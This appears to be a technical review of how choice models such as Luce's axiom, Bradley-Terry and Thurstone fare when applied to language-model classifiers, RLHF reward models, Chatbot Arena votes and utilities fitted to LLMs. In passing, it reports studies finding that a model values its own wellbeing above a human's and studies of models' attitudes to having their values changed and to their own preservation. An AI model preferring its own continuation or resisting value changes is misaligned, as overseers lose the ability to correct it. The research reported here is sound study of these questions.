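Jev rounds its probabilities to whole percentage points, so the log-odds are unreliable when one label gets 0% or 1%. The researchers therefore measured shifts on the 647 texts for which A and B each got at least 5%, and added half a percentage point to every probability before taking logarithms. The results provide little evidence about texts that are easy for Jev to label.

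Repeated calls also give different answers. In about 40% of texts, three identical requests did not all return the same probabilities. This noise makes shifts look larger than they are, because a random change in either direction counts as movement. To remove it, the researchers ran every menu twice and calculated

y = (shift)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

where n₂ is the difference between the two runs of the two-option menu and n₃ is the same difference for the three-option menu. The observed squared shift is, on average, the true squared shift plus the noise variance of both menus. The difference between two runs contains two doses of noise, so half its square estimates the variance of one. The subtraction therefore leaves the true squared shift.

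They then averaged y over the texts and took the square root to get a root-mean-square (RMS) shift. For example, if the RMS is 0.26 nats for the raw shifts and 0.16 nats for the noise, it is about 0.20 nats for the real shifts. On simulated data with no real effect, y averaged zero.

### What different labels do

Each added label changed the odds more than noise alone would. In the table, a positive average shift favours the correct label. The ranges in the second column cover the two main datasets, customer messages and assistant requests, while the last column covers only customer messages.

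| Added label | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift, label last | Average shift, label first | Share the label took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1% |
| Random, same subject | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 1.3% |
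| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 10.4% |

Unrelated labels barely shift the odds on average, but their RMS shift is not close to zero, so they raise the odds for some texts and lower them for others. Labels that resemble the wrong answer produce a more consistent similarity effect. When such a label comes last, the 95% confidence interval for the average shift is +0.07 to +0.12, which rules out an attraction effect for the average text.

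The paper leaves a test of regularity to future work, but the first row implies violations. If A and B start at 65% and 35%, a shift of 0.2 nats moves 4 or 5 percentage points from one to the other. The unrelated label takes only 0.1%, so one of the original labels gains share. This can happen without an attraction effect, since the added label isn't a worse version of either.

The practical effect on answers was small. Adding one label changed Jev's top choice for 5–6% of the customer messages, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase, compared with 1% for an identical repeat. Accuracy stayed near 86%. The effect was at least as strong when the labels had names like "Option 37" and a separate description gave their meaning, so the wording of the names can't be the only cause.

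Changing the order of the options can alter answers about as often as adding one. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the options changed 5.3% of answers from the same Jev version across five sets of questions. On open models, they also scored each of 20 options on its own, kept the three best in place and shuffled the 17 less likely ones. This changed 15% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 18% when they shuffled all 20.

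A researcher who compares a short menu with a longer one, using a single ordering of each, may mistake an effect of option order for an effect of the added option. The Jev study reduces this risk by averaging over both orders of A and B.

### The paraphrase

The paraphrase plays the part of the second bus, so it can separate Luce's axiom from elimination by aspects. The table gives average probabilities for 547 texts, and both predictions assume that the two wordings are equally attractive:

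| | Correct label | Wrong label | Its paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 66% | 34% | |
| After, under Luce's axiom | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| After, under elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After, observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Adding a second wording of the wrong label raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.37 nats against the original wording and lowered them by 0.11 against both wordings together. Elimination by aspects predicts shifts of +0.69 and 0, and Luce's axiom predicts 0 and −0.69, so the researchers classify the result as intermediate.

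The nested logit can fit both numbers if the paraphrase is less attractive than the original. In that model, the nest parameter λ equals the fall against both wordings divided by the sum of the two shifts, which gives 0.11/0.48, or 0.23. The two wordings would then be close substitutes, and much of the gap between the result and elimination by aspects would come from the wordings' unequal appeal. Checking this would require offering the paraphrase alone against the correct label, which the study did not do.

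### Longer lists

In another experiment, A and B stayed in the first two places while the list grew to as many as 255 labels.

| Labels on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMS shift, unrelated labels added | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift, related labels added | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The shift grows by roughly the same amount each time the list of labels doubles in length. A shift of 1 nat can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, so a business that sends cases to human review when the probability falls below a threshold would need to reset that threshold whenever the list changes much. Adding unrelated labels also lowered accuracy, from 85.3% with two labels to 81.4% with 255. On the longest lists, the unrelated labels lowered the log-odds of the correct label by an average of 0.31 nats.

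Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated this kind of test on Laya, a small open model that also returns a probability for each option. Each time the list doubled, the odds moved towards the correct answer, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version they had trained further. These figures refer to the model's raw logits. The software divides the further-trained version's logits by 5 before calculating probabilities, so users of that version would see shifts of 0.16 to 0.41 nats.

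Khan and colleagues' shift is in the opposite direction from Jev's on long lists, but their lists were much shorter, with at most 12 options. Jev's average shift was also slightly positive on lists of four and eight. Khan and colleagues also measured the odds against a randomly chosen wrong answer instead of the strongest one, which could contribute to the difference.

Laya's released version also violates the axiom for a purely mechanical reason. Its software divides the logits by 1.00 for lists of six to ten options and by 0.5 for longer lists. Adding an eleventh option therefore doubles all the log-odds even if the logits stay the same. Khan and colleagues undid this step before measuring the shifts.

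They also used Laya's answers to questions about pairs to predict its answers to full lists. This worked fairly well for overall accuracy. When a prediction counted as correct if the right answer won all its pairs, the predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's actual accuracy on the longest lists. It worked poorly for probabilities, as the predicted probability of the right answer was off by 9 to 23 points on average.

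### Scoring each option separately

The Jev study includes two other systems for comparison. Kev-4B scores each label separately, then scales the scores to add up to 100%. The second system puts the whole list in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and reads off the probability of each label's name. The accuracy figures below are for texts that were difficult for Jev, with unrelated labels added to the longer list.

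| System | RMS shift from one added label (nats) | Accuracy, 2 labels | Accuracy, 255 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 75% | 58% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 73% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 55% | 50% |

Kev-4B's odds hardly moved, as expected from its design. Adding the paraphrase lowered the correct label's odds against the two wordings combined by 0.56 nats, which matches Luce's axiom if the paraphrase has about three quarters of the original's weight. Constant odds did not make Kev-4B more accurate, and it lost the most accuracy on long lists, where every wrong label takes its own share of the probability. The Qwen model barely beat chance even with two labels, so its large shifts may not be typical of more capable models given a list in a prompt.

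Jev can also judge labels one at a time. When the researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each label, adding labels changed the ratios between the probabilities of "yes" by less than 0.02 nats, so the odds were practically constant. But picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. With 128 labels, the gap was almost 16 points (69.3% against 84.9%). Ties explain little of the gap, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls.

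### Preferences and right answers

Jev's probabilities are estimates of which label is correct, so adding an irrelevant label should not change the odds between the others. Suppose a message has a 50% chance of being about a refund, a 30% chance of being about a delivery and a 20% chance of being about something else. If the third possibility is ruled out, the odds between the first two stay at 5 to 3. If Jev's odds change when such a label is added, at least one of its estimates, before or after the addition, must be wrong. This standard does not apply to a choice between a safer and a riskier portfolio, where a shift shows only that the model has no single fixed strength of preference.

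The sizes of the shifts are also hard to compare. Most of the portfolio figures exceed Jev's 0.20 to 0.52 nats, but they are averages of scores, and sampling noise inflates the GPT and Claude scores. The Jev study removes this noise but leaves out texts on which Jev strongly favours one label, while the portfolio menus include one-sided choices. Jev is also a single specialised model, so its results can't be generalised to chat models.

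*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models' answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, also changed when one answer option was removed. In its example, a model asked how important family is answers "very important" 84% of the time and "not very important" 7% of the time. Removing "not at all important", which it almost never chose, changes these figures to 75% and 15%, lowering the log odds of "very important" over "not very important" by 0.88 nats. However, the removal also makes "not very important" the lowest answer on the scale, which may change its meaning.

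## Near-copies in reward models and chatbot rankings, 2023 to 2026

Developers also fit the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between answers written by language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model that predicts people's preferences gives each answer one score, which serves as its utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the next stage of training ideally multiplies the chatbot's probability of giving an answer by e^(βr), up to a constant factor, where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If β is 10, a gap of 0.3 between two scores changes the odds between the answers by a factor of about 20, so a small error in the scores can greatly change how often the chatbot gives each answer.

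Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, gives each model one score instead of scoring each answer. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena's published ranking software uses the Bradley-Terry model, with an extension for differences in style.

Reward modeling and chatbot ranking both involve many near-copies. A chatbot that answers the same question several times often paraphrases itself, and a leaderboard lists successive versions of one model.

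### Dogs, cats and felines

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" get equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it gets the same score. When all three are offered, the logit model therefore predicts that each gets a third of the choices, although adding a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch.

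Their alternative, the dichotomy model, has two types of people and two categories of message. Each person picks at random among the menu's messages in their preferred category. "Dog" then keeps its half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each, as in the common-sense answer for the car and the two buses.

A reward model that assumes constant odds can learn the wrong lesson from people who choose this way:

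1. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Each menu holds two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's.
2. The 60% divide their choices between two answers, which get 30% each. The minority's answer gets all of the remaining 40%.
3. To reproduce these shares, the reward model has to score the minority's answer ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29 nats, above each of the others.
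4. A chatbot trained to earn a high reward then gives the answer that most people like less, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

If each menu had contained one answer of each kind, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the majority's answer would have scored 0.41 nats higher.

Xu and colleagues also prove a general condition for the reversal. Suppose the chatbot itself writes the menus, each with n answers, and a share z of its answers are of the majority's kind. In the long run, the reward model favours the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

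F = (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

F is the average share of majority-style answers on menus that contain both kinds. For pairs, F is always 1/2, so any majority is enough to avoid a reversal. For a chatbot that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, F is 60% with three answers per menu and 66% with four. On these larger menus, the more often the chatbot writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be to avoid a reversal.

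The researchers tested this on a reward model with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the human raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests.

The reward model was then trained on 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's answers still won about 70% of the choices, but the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. GPT-4's three similar answers had split the 70%, getting about 23% each, while GPT-3.5's single short answer got 30%. The experiment used one prompt, simulated people and menus built to contain three similar answers, so it shows that this effect can occur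 in a real reward model, but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues left the design of a better method to future work, but they suggested turning each choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices, with the chosen answer beating each of the others. This would change nothing in their own example, because the minority's answer would still beat each majority answer by 4 to 3. Asking about each pair separately would work, and so would asking people to rank all three answers, since 60% would then place each majority answer above the minority's.

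Some training methods go wrong even when people choose between only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of tastes in a population, trains the chatbot so that its odds of giving one answer rather than another match people's odds of choosing it. Suppose the majority's preferred kind of answer has 10 possible wordings and the minority's has 100. If 60% of people prefer the majority's kind, each majority wording should be 1.5 times as probable as each minority wording. But there are ten times as many minority wordings, so the chatbot gives the majority's kind of answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

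### Copies in pairwise data

Standard RLHF compares answers in pairs, so it avoids the reversal in the Oppenheimer experiment. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an answer can still change the reward model's scores. When the data cover every pair equally, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others, much as the Borda count does in voting. Adding copies of one answer gives it more weight in the other answers' averages.

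In this example, three answers A, B and C have the win rates shown, and someone then adds C', a copy of C:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average with C' added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 75% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| C | 40% | 25% | | 32.5% | 38.3% |

B overtakes A because B does especially well against C, which now counts twice. Nobody's preferences have changed, and 60% of people still prefer A to B. The copy affects the scores only because one score per answer can't fit these win rates exactly. By the product rule, A should beat C 82% of the time. If it did, the scores would fit all three pairs exactly, and adding the copy wouldn't change them.

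Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. An answer and its near-copy then share one weight instead of each getting a full one. In the example, C and C' would each count half, and A would stay ahead.

The researchers tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated the readers, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies, after which descriptions that mentioned art scored highest. The weighted method gave similar averages with and without the copies. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and don't claim that it is common in practice.

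The repair also needs a measure of how close two answers are. Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty from finding duplicates to deciding what counts as close. They also discuss Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores and instead trains the chatbot to win pairwise comparisons against any rival. Exact copies don't affect the idealised form of this method, but near-copies can, however close they are.

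Another approach is to learn from the choices themselves which options are alike. Pairwise choices are not enough for this in general. Choices of the best of three options can mislead a plain reward model, but Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that such choices determine every mean and correlation in a probit model, apart from the arbitrary zero and scale.

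So far the practical gain over the logit model is small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others the person would prefer. On one set of sushi rankings, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 68% of the time, compared with about 66% for the logit model. The two models were about equally accurate on jokes and films.

### Votes between related chatbots

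Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect of near-copies in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. If two related models are near-copies, the better one should beat the other more often than their scores imply, as with Savage's two bicycles.

Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B fit this prediction. Their results against the same other models imply that the 70B model should win 60.3% of the non-tied votes between them. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, so the log-odds were 0.61 nats instead of the implied 0.42.

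To measure the effect across all models, the researchers added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. After they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 non-tied votes, 1.14 million votes remained. The last column shows what a 60% win rate, predicted from the scores alone, becomes.

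| Relation | Pairs | k | 95% interval | 60% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 64% |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 62% |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 61% |

Votes were more decisive between more closely related models. In the nested logit, the multiplier k equals 1/λ, so these multipliers correspond to nest parameters (λ) of 0.73, 0.79 and 0.89. A smaller set of votes on 53 newer models from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Each of these three estimates is uncertain, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

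### Ties, timing and wording

Voters also declared ties more often between related models: in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Dropping the ties could exaggerate how one-sided these contests are, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis with ties included. They also checked whether the timing of the votes or the mix of prompts could explain the result.

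| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Votes reweighted to the same mix of prompts | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

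The multiplier stays above 1 throughout, but including ties roughly halves the amount by which it exceeds 1 for versions. A lab measuring how much better its new version is should therefore first decide how to count ties.

Timing matters because models and voters change over time, and Arena shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor. Using separate weekly scores hardly changes the result. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together doesn't by itself make votes more decisive.

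Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also finds that no single score per model can reproduce the Arena votes, but suggests a different cause, voters' limited attention. A large difference in quality can still produce a split close to 50/50 if it is hard to notice. Bakshi and colleagues object that this predicts less decisive votes between near-copies, whereas they found more decisive ones. The main analysis leaves out ties, which inattentive voters might declare, but the multipliers still exceed 1 when each tie counts as half a win, so limited attention can't be the whole explanation.

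Similar wording may be part of the reason. In the 2025 votes, the multiplier rose by about 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in two models' wording. Knowing which models were related added almost nothing to predictions that already used this similarity. In the summer 2024 votes, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still improved the predictions. In both periods, similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity of wording or formatting. These are correlations, and related models may write alike because they share training data and methods.

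Differences in taste between voters could also produce the pattern, as in the example of car lovers and bus lovers. Arena's data can't distinguish the effect of these differences from the effect of similarity as a single voter perceives it.

### The ranking and the odds

Correcting for family relationships barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2024 votes, the average model's score changed by 2.2 points on Arena's Elo scale, and no score changed by more than 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two models from the same family swapped order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

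The correction matters more for the odds between related models. On held-out 2024 votes, the plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the multipliers roughly halved this error. However, most of the overall improvement in prediction came from predicting more ties between related models rather than from better odds of winning. When the researchers fitted a correction to the 2024 votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

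A lab can avoid the problem by asking people to compare its new version directly with the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Comparisons with other models left an error of about 2.5 points however many votes the lab collected, because the Bradley-Terry formula converted those votes into the wrong odds.

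Reward models might underestimate differences between two similar answers in the same way, but the evidence is inconclusive. In a large set of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same model. The estimate dropped to 1.02 in the part of the data used for training, and judgements were less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

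### A third answer on the menu

Bakshi and colleagues tested how adding a near-copy affects the choices of language model judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts. They included two pairs that differed in version, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two pairs that differed in size, such as Qwen3 14B and 32B. Four judges read two or three anonymous answers at a time and replied with the letter of the best one, for a total of 138,400 judgements.

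The main test compares two menus of three answers. Both include an answer from the same sibling and one from an outsider. The third answer comes from the other sibling in one menu and from an unrelated model of similar strength in the other. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing the outsider over the first sibling are the same in both menus. If siblings take votes mainly from each other, those odds are higher when both siblings are present. The third answers need to be similar in strength because a judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content can otherwise shift the odds.

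The researchers compared such menus for 16 combinations of siblings and an outsider, each in three orders. They also fitted a nested logit model that allowed for position bias and random answers, separately to the two-option and three-option menus.

| Judge | Shift, all prompts pooled (nats) | Shift within prompts (nats) | λ for versions, two answers / three | λ for sizes, two answers / three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
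| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 | +0.12 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 1.10 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 | −0.04 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 | −0.10 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 1.03 / 1.21 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.03 | | |

With all prompts pooled, adding the second sibling raised the outsider's odds by an average of 0.10 nats (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This similarity effect is much smaller than the 0.69 nats that elimination by aspects predicts for exact copies.

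Much of the pooled shift may come from differences between prompts. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling can produce a shift even if a judge satisfies Luce's axiom on each prompt. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 nats, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear shift of 0.12 nats, so differences between prompts don't fully explain the pooled shift for those two judges.

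Human choices add little evidence that related models take choices from each other. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen, ratings of related models rose and fell together. But only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took choices from each other, with a shift of 0.40 nats.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception when the siblings differed in size. Its λ on menus of three was 1.21 (interval 1.03 to 1.40), which means that the larger sibling took votes from the outsider more than from the smaller sibling.

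The nested logit is supposed to use the same λ for every menu, but several estimates in the table differ considerably between two and three answers. For three of the four judges, using the λ values fitted to pairs to predict choices among three answers, including both siblings, gave worse predictions than the plain logit, which makes no correction for siblings.

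## Utilities fitted to language models since 2025, and what the violations do to them

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 language models. The utilities for GPT-4o imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also drew conclusions about the models' politics, patience and attitude to having their own values changed. Near-copies in the list of outcomes can distort such utilities.

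### From answers to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues' program chooses which pairs of outcomes to compare in rounds. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits utilities to the model's choices. It then selects new pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and have appeared in few comparisons, queries the model on them, refits the utilities, and repeats.

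The researchers tested each fit on pairs left out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the language model more often picked the outcome to which the fit gave a probability above 50%. In larger models, accuracy was steadily higher and preference cycles were rarer. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest models.

An exchange rate takes a further step. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same good, such as N lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

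U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. If the curves for countries X and Y have the same slope a, then one life in Y is worth this many lives in X:

N = e^((b(Y) − b(X))/a)

A utility gap of only 2.3 times a therefore gives a rate of ten to one. The rate also depends exponentially on errors in the gap, so if a is 0.3, an error of 0.2 nearly doubles or halves the rate.

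### What the fit assumes

Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own standard deviation and assumes independent noise. Applying their results to choices among more than two outcomes also requires each outcome's mean and standard deviation to stay the same regardless of the other options.

These assumptions differ from Luce's axiom. Suppose A and B have the same mean, but A's standard deviation is 3 and B's is 1. The chooser picks each half the time. If we add C, with a mean one unit higher and a standard deviation of 1, C gets about 50% of the choices, A 35% and B 15%, so the odds of A against B rise from even to about 2.4 to 1. An option needs an unusually high draw to beat C, and A has more of these than B because its standard deviation is larger.

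Thurstone's model can thus break constant odds by a wide margin, though like any random utility model it obeys regularity.

Other researchers use less flexible models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts with one fixed standard deviation throughout. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for position bias. These models fit only one number per option, so they can absorb less of a violation, and more of it distorts the estimated utilities.

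### One near-copy in the item pool

As with the copied answers in reward-model data, near-copies in an item pool can bias utilities fitted only to pairwise choices. In an invented example, A is a trip to Rome, B is a trip to Paris, and D is the same Paris trip with a slightly worse hotel. The chooser is indifferent between A and B. It chooses B over D 95% of the time because the two differ only in the hotel, but it chooses A over D only 80% of the time.

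When each pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities reproduce each option's total wins. A's win rates in its two comparisons sum to 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, and B's sum to 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45. With D set at 0, the fitted utilities are 1.83 for A and 2.08 for B. This puts Paris (B) 0.25 nats ahead of Rome (A), so the fit predicts that the chooser picks Paris over Rome 56% of the time, although the observed figure is 50%.

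More near-copies make the error larger. The table assumes that all inferior versions of the Paris trip have the same win rates as D and tie with one another.

| Inferior versions of B in the pool | Fitted lead of B over A (nats) | Predicted choice of B over A | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 64% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 73% | 50% |

Including inferior versions of the Rome trip would put Rome ahead instead. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore unintentionally determine which of two equally popular options ranks higher.

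Mazeika and colleagues' model can get around this because it gives each option its own standard deviation. It can match all three percentages exactly by giving A and B the same mean and making A's noise about 2.6 times as large as B's and D's. But this fit attributes the pattern to unusually noisy utility for Rome, when the real cause is that the two Paris trips are easy to compare. If B beats some unrelated option 80% of the time, and that option's noise is like B's, the fit predicts that A will beat it only 67% of the time.

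This solution fails if the pool also contains an inferior Rome trip with the mirror-image win rates. The inferior Paris trip requires A to be noisier than B and the inferior Rome trip requires the reverse, so a model with independent normal noise cannot fit both sets of win rates.

Exchange-rate experiments contain many near-copies because they offer the same good in several quantities. It may be much easier for a model to compare 500 lives with 600 in one country than to compare lives in two countries. If so, a fit that assumes independent noise would tend to make the slope *a* too steep and push the exchange rate towards one to one.

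One-sided pairs can also make predictions about other pairs unstable, as *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows mathematically. Suppose i beats k 99% of the time and j beats k 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that i beats j 67% of the time. If training noise moves the first figure from 99% to 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. If it moves it to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96%. Ten or even a hundred answers per pair are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

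Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking mostly about pairs of outcomes with similar utilities. As a result, the estimated gap between two outcomes with very different utilities depends on many comparisons across smaller gaps, each with its own error.

### From pairs to a menu of three

The same pairwise answers are compatible with quite different choices from a larger menu, as the table shows for a menu of all three trips. The last row assumes that D is a decoy that shifts the odds towards B by 0.37 nats, about the size of the effect in the 1982 experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto.

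| Account of the chooser | A (Rome) | B (Paris) | D (worse Paris) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, fitted to the pairs | 41.0% | 52.5% | 6.6% |
| Thurstone with unequal noise, fitted to the pairs | 49.6% | 48.5% | 1.9% |
| A chooser with an attraction effect | 40.1% | 58.0% | 1.9% |

The worst trip's share is more than three times as large in the first row as in the second. The third row describes someone whose pairwise choices match the data exactly.

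Researchers can't tell some models apart even when they offer all three options. Suppose the three trips have equally noisy utilities, but the two Paris trips share some of their noise, with a correlation of 0.74. This model makes the same predictions as the one with unequal noise, for every pair and for the menu of three. Distinguishing them requires a fourth, unrelated option. The shared-noise model predicts that A and B do equally well against it, while the unequal-noise model predicts that A does worse than B.

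These are calculations, but experiments give reason to expect the problem in practice. Adding one portfolio or label shifted the odds in the tests by Buchanan and Foster and in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a correction for related chatbots to data on pairs, and it worsened predictions for menus of three for most of the judges in their study.

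### What a hotel club is worth

Fitting utilities to larger menus avoids extrapolating from pairs, but the fitted utilities then include the effects of the menu. Suppose each extra dollar lowers a hotel room's utility by 0.1 nats, and a guest is indifferent between a plain room and one with breakfast that costs $10 more. Breakfast is then worth 1 nat, or $10. Now suppose every menu also includes the breakfast room at a higher price. If this decoy raises the log-odds of choosing the cheaper breakfast room over the plain one by 0.37 nats, a logit model with the same price effect would give breakfast a value of $13.70, even though the guest likes breakfast no more than before.

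Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, show how easily the prompt affects such dollar values. They told each model to choose between two hotel rooms for a user, with no information about the user's tastes. From 240 such choices, they estimated how much each room feature adds to utility, then divided this by the effect of one Hong Kong dollar to get the model's willingness to pay for the feature. With only two rooms per menu, the study doesn't test the effect of adding options, but analysts use the same calculation for larger menus. The last column gives estimates for human guests from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel.

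| Feature (HK$ per night) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

The prompt described club access at more length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut this description, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, so the extra words accounted for more than half of its apparent preference for the club.

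Information about the user had an even larger effect. When the models were given three earlier choices in which the user took the more expensive room, the value of the club rose 6-fold for Llama, 8-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's value for the club reached HK$92,562, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. This figure doesn't describe what anyone would pay. It is so large because the calculation divides by the effect of price on Gemini's choices, which was close to zero.

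A travel assistant has to respond to the user in this way to be useful, but this means the HK$849 in the table is Gemini's value under one prompt rather than a general property of the model.

The fits looked good, scoring 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini on a scale where 0 means that the features explain nothing. Swapping the two rooms gave similar coefficients, although Llama's fit implies that it would pick the first of two identical rooms 88% of the time. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left out the results because those models often picked the first room whatever it offered, and some fits implied a preference for higher prices. A longer description still had an effect despite the good fits.

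### When the ranking holds and the exchange rate moves

An ordinal use of utilities, such as saying that a model prefers curing a disease to receiving money, relies only on their order, which depends only on which option wins more often. A cardinal use, such as calculating an exchange rate, relies on the size of the gaps between utilities. These gaps are estimated from how often each option wins, so they also depend on the assumed noise.

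Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested both uses by changing the task around the choice. They asked five models about every pair of 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, in five settings. One setting was the bare question, and in the other four the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They fitted a separate Thurstone model in each setting, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero.

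The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Even so, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The changes were large for outcomes about human life, animals and the model's own preservation, and small for world events such as nuclear war.

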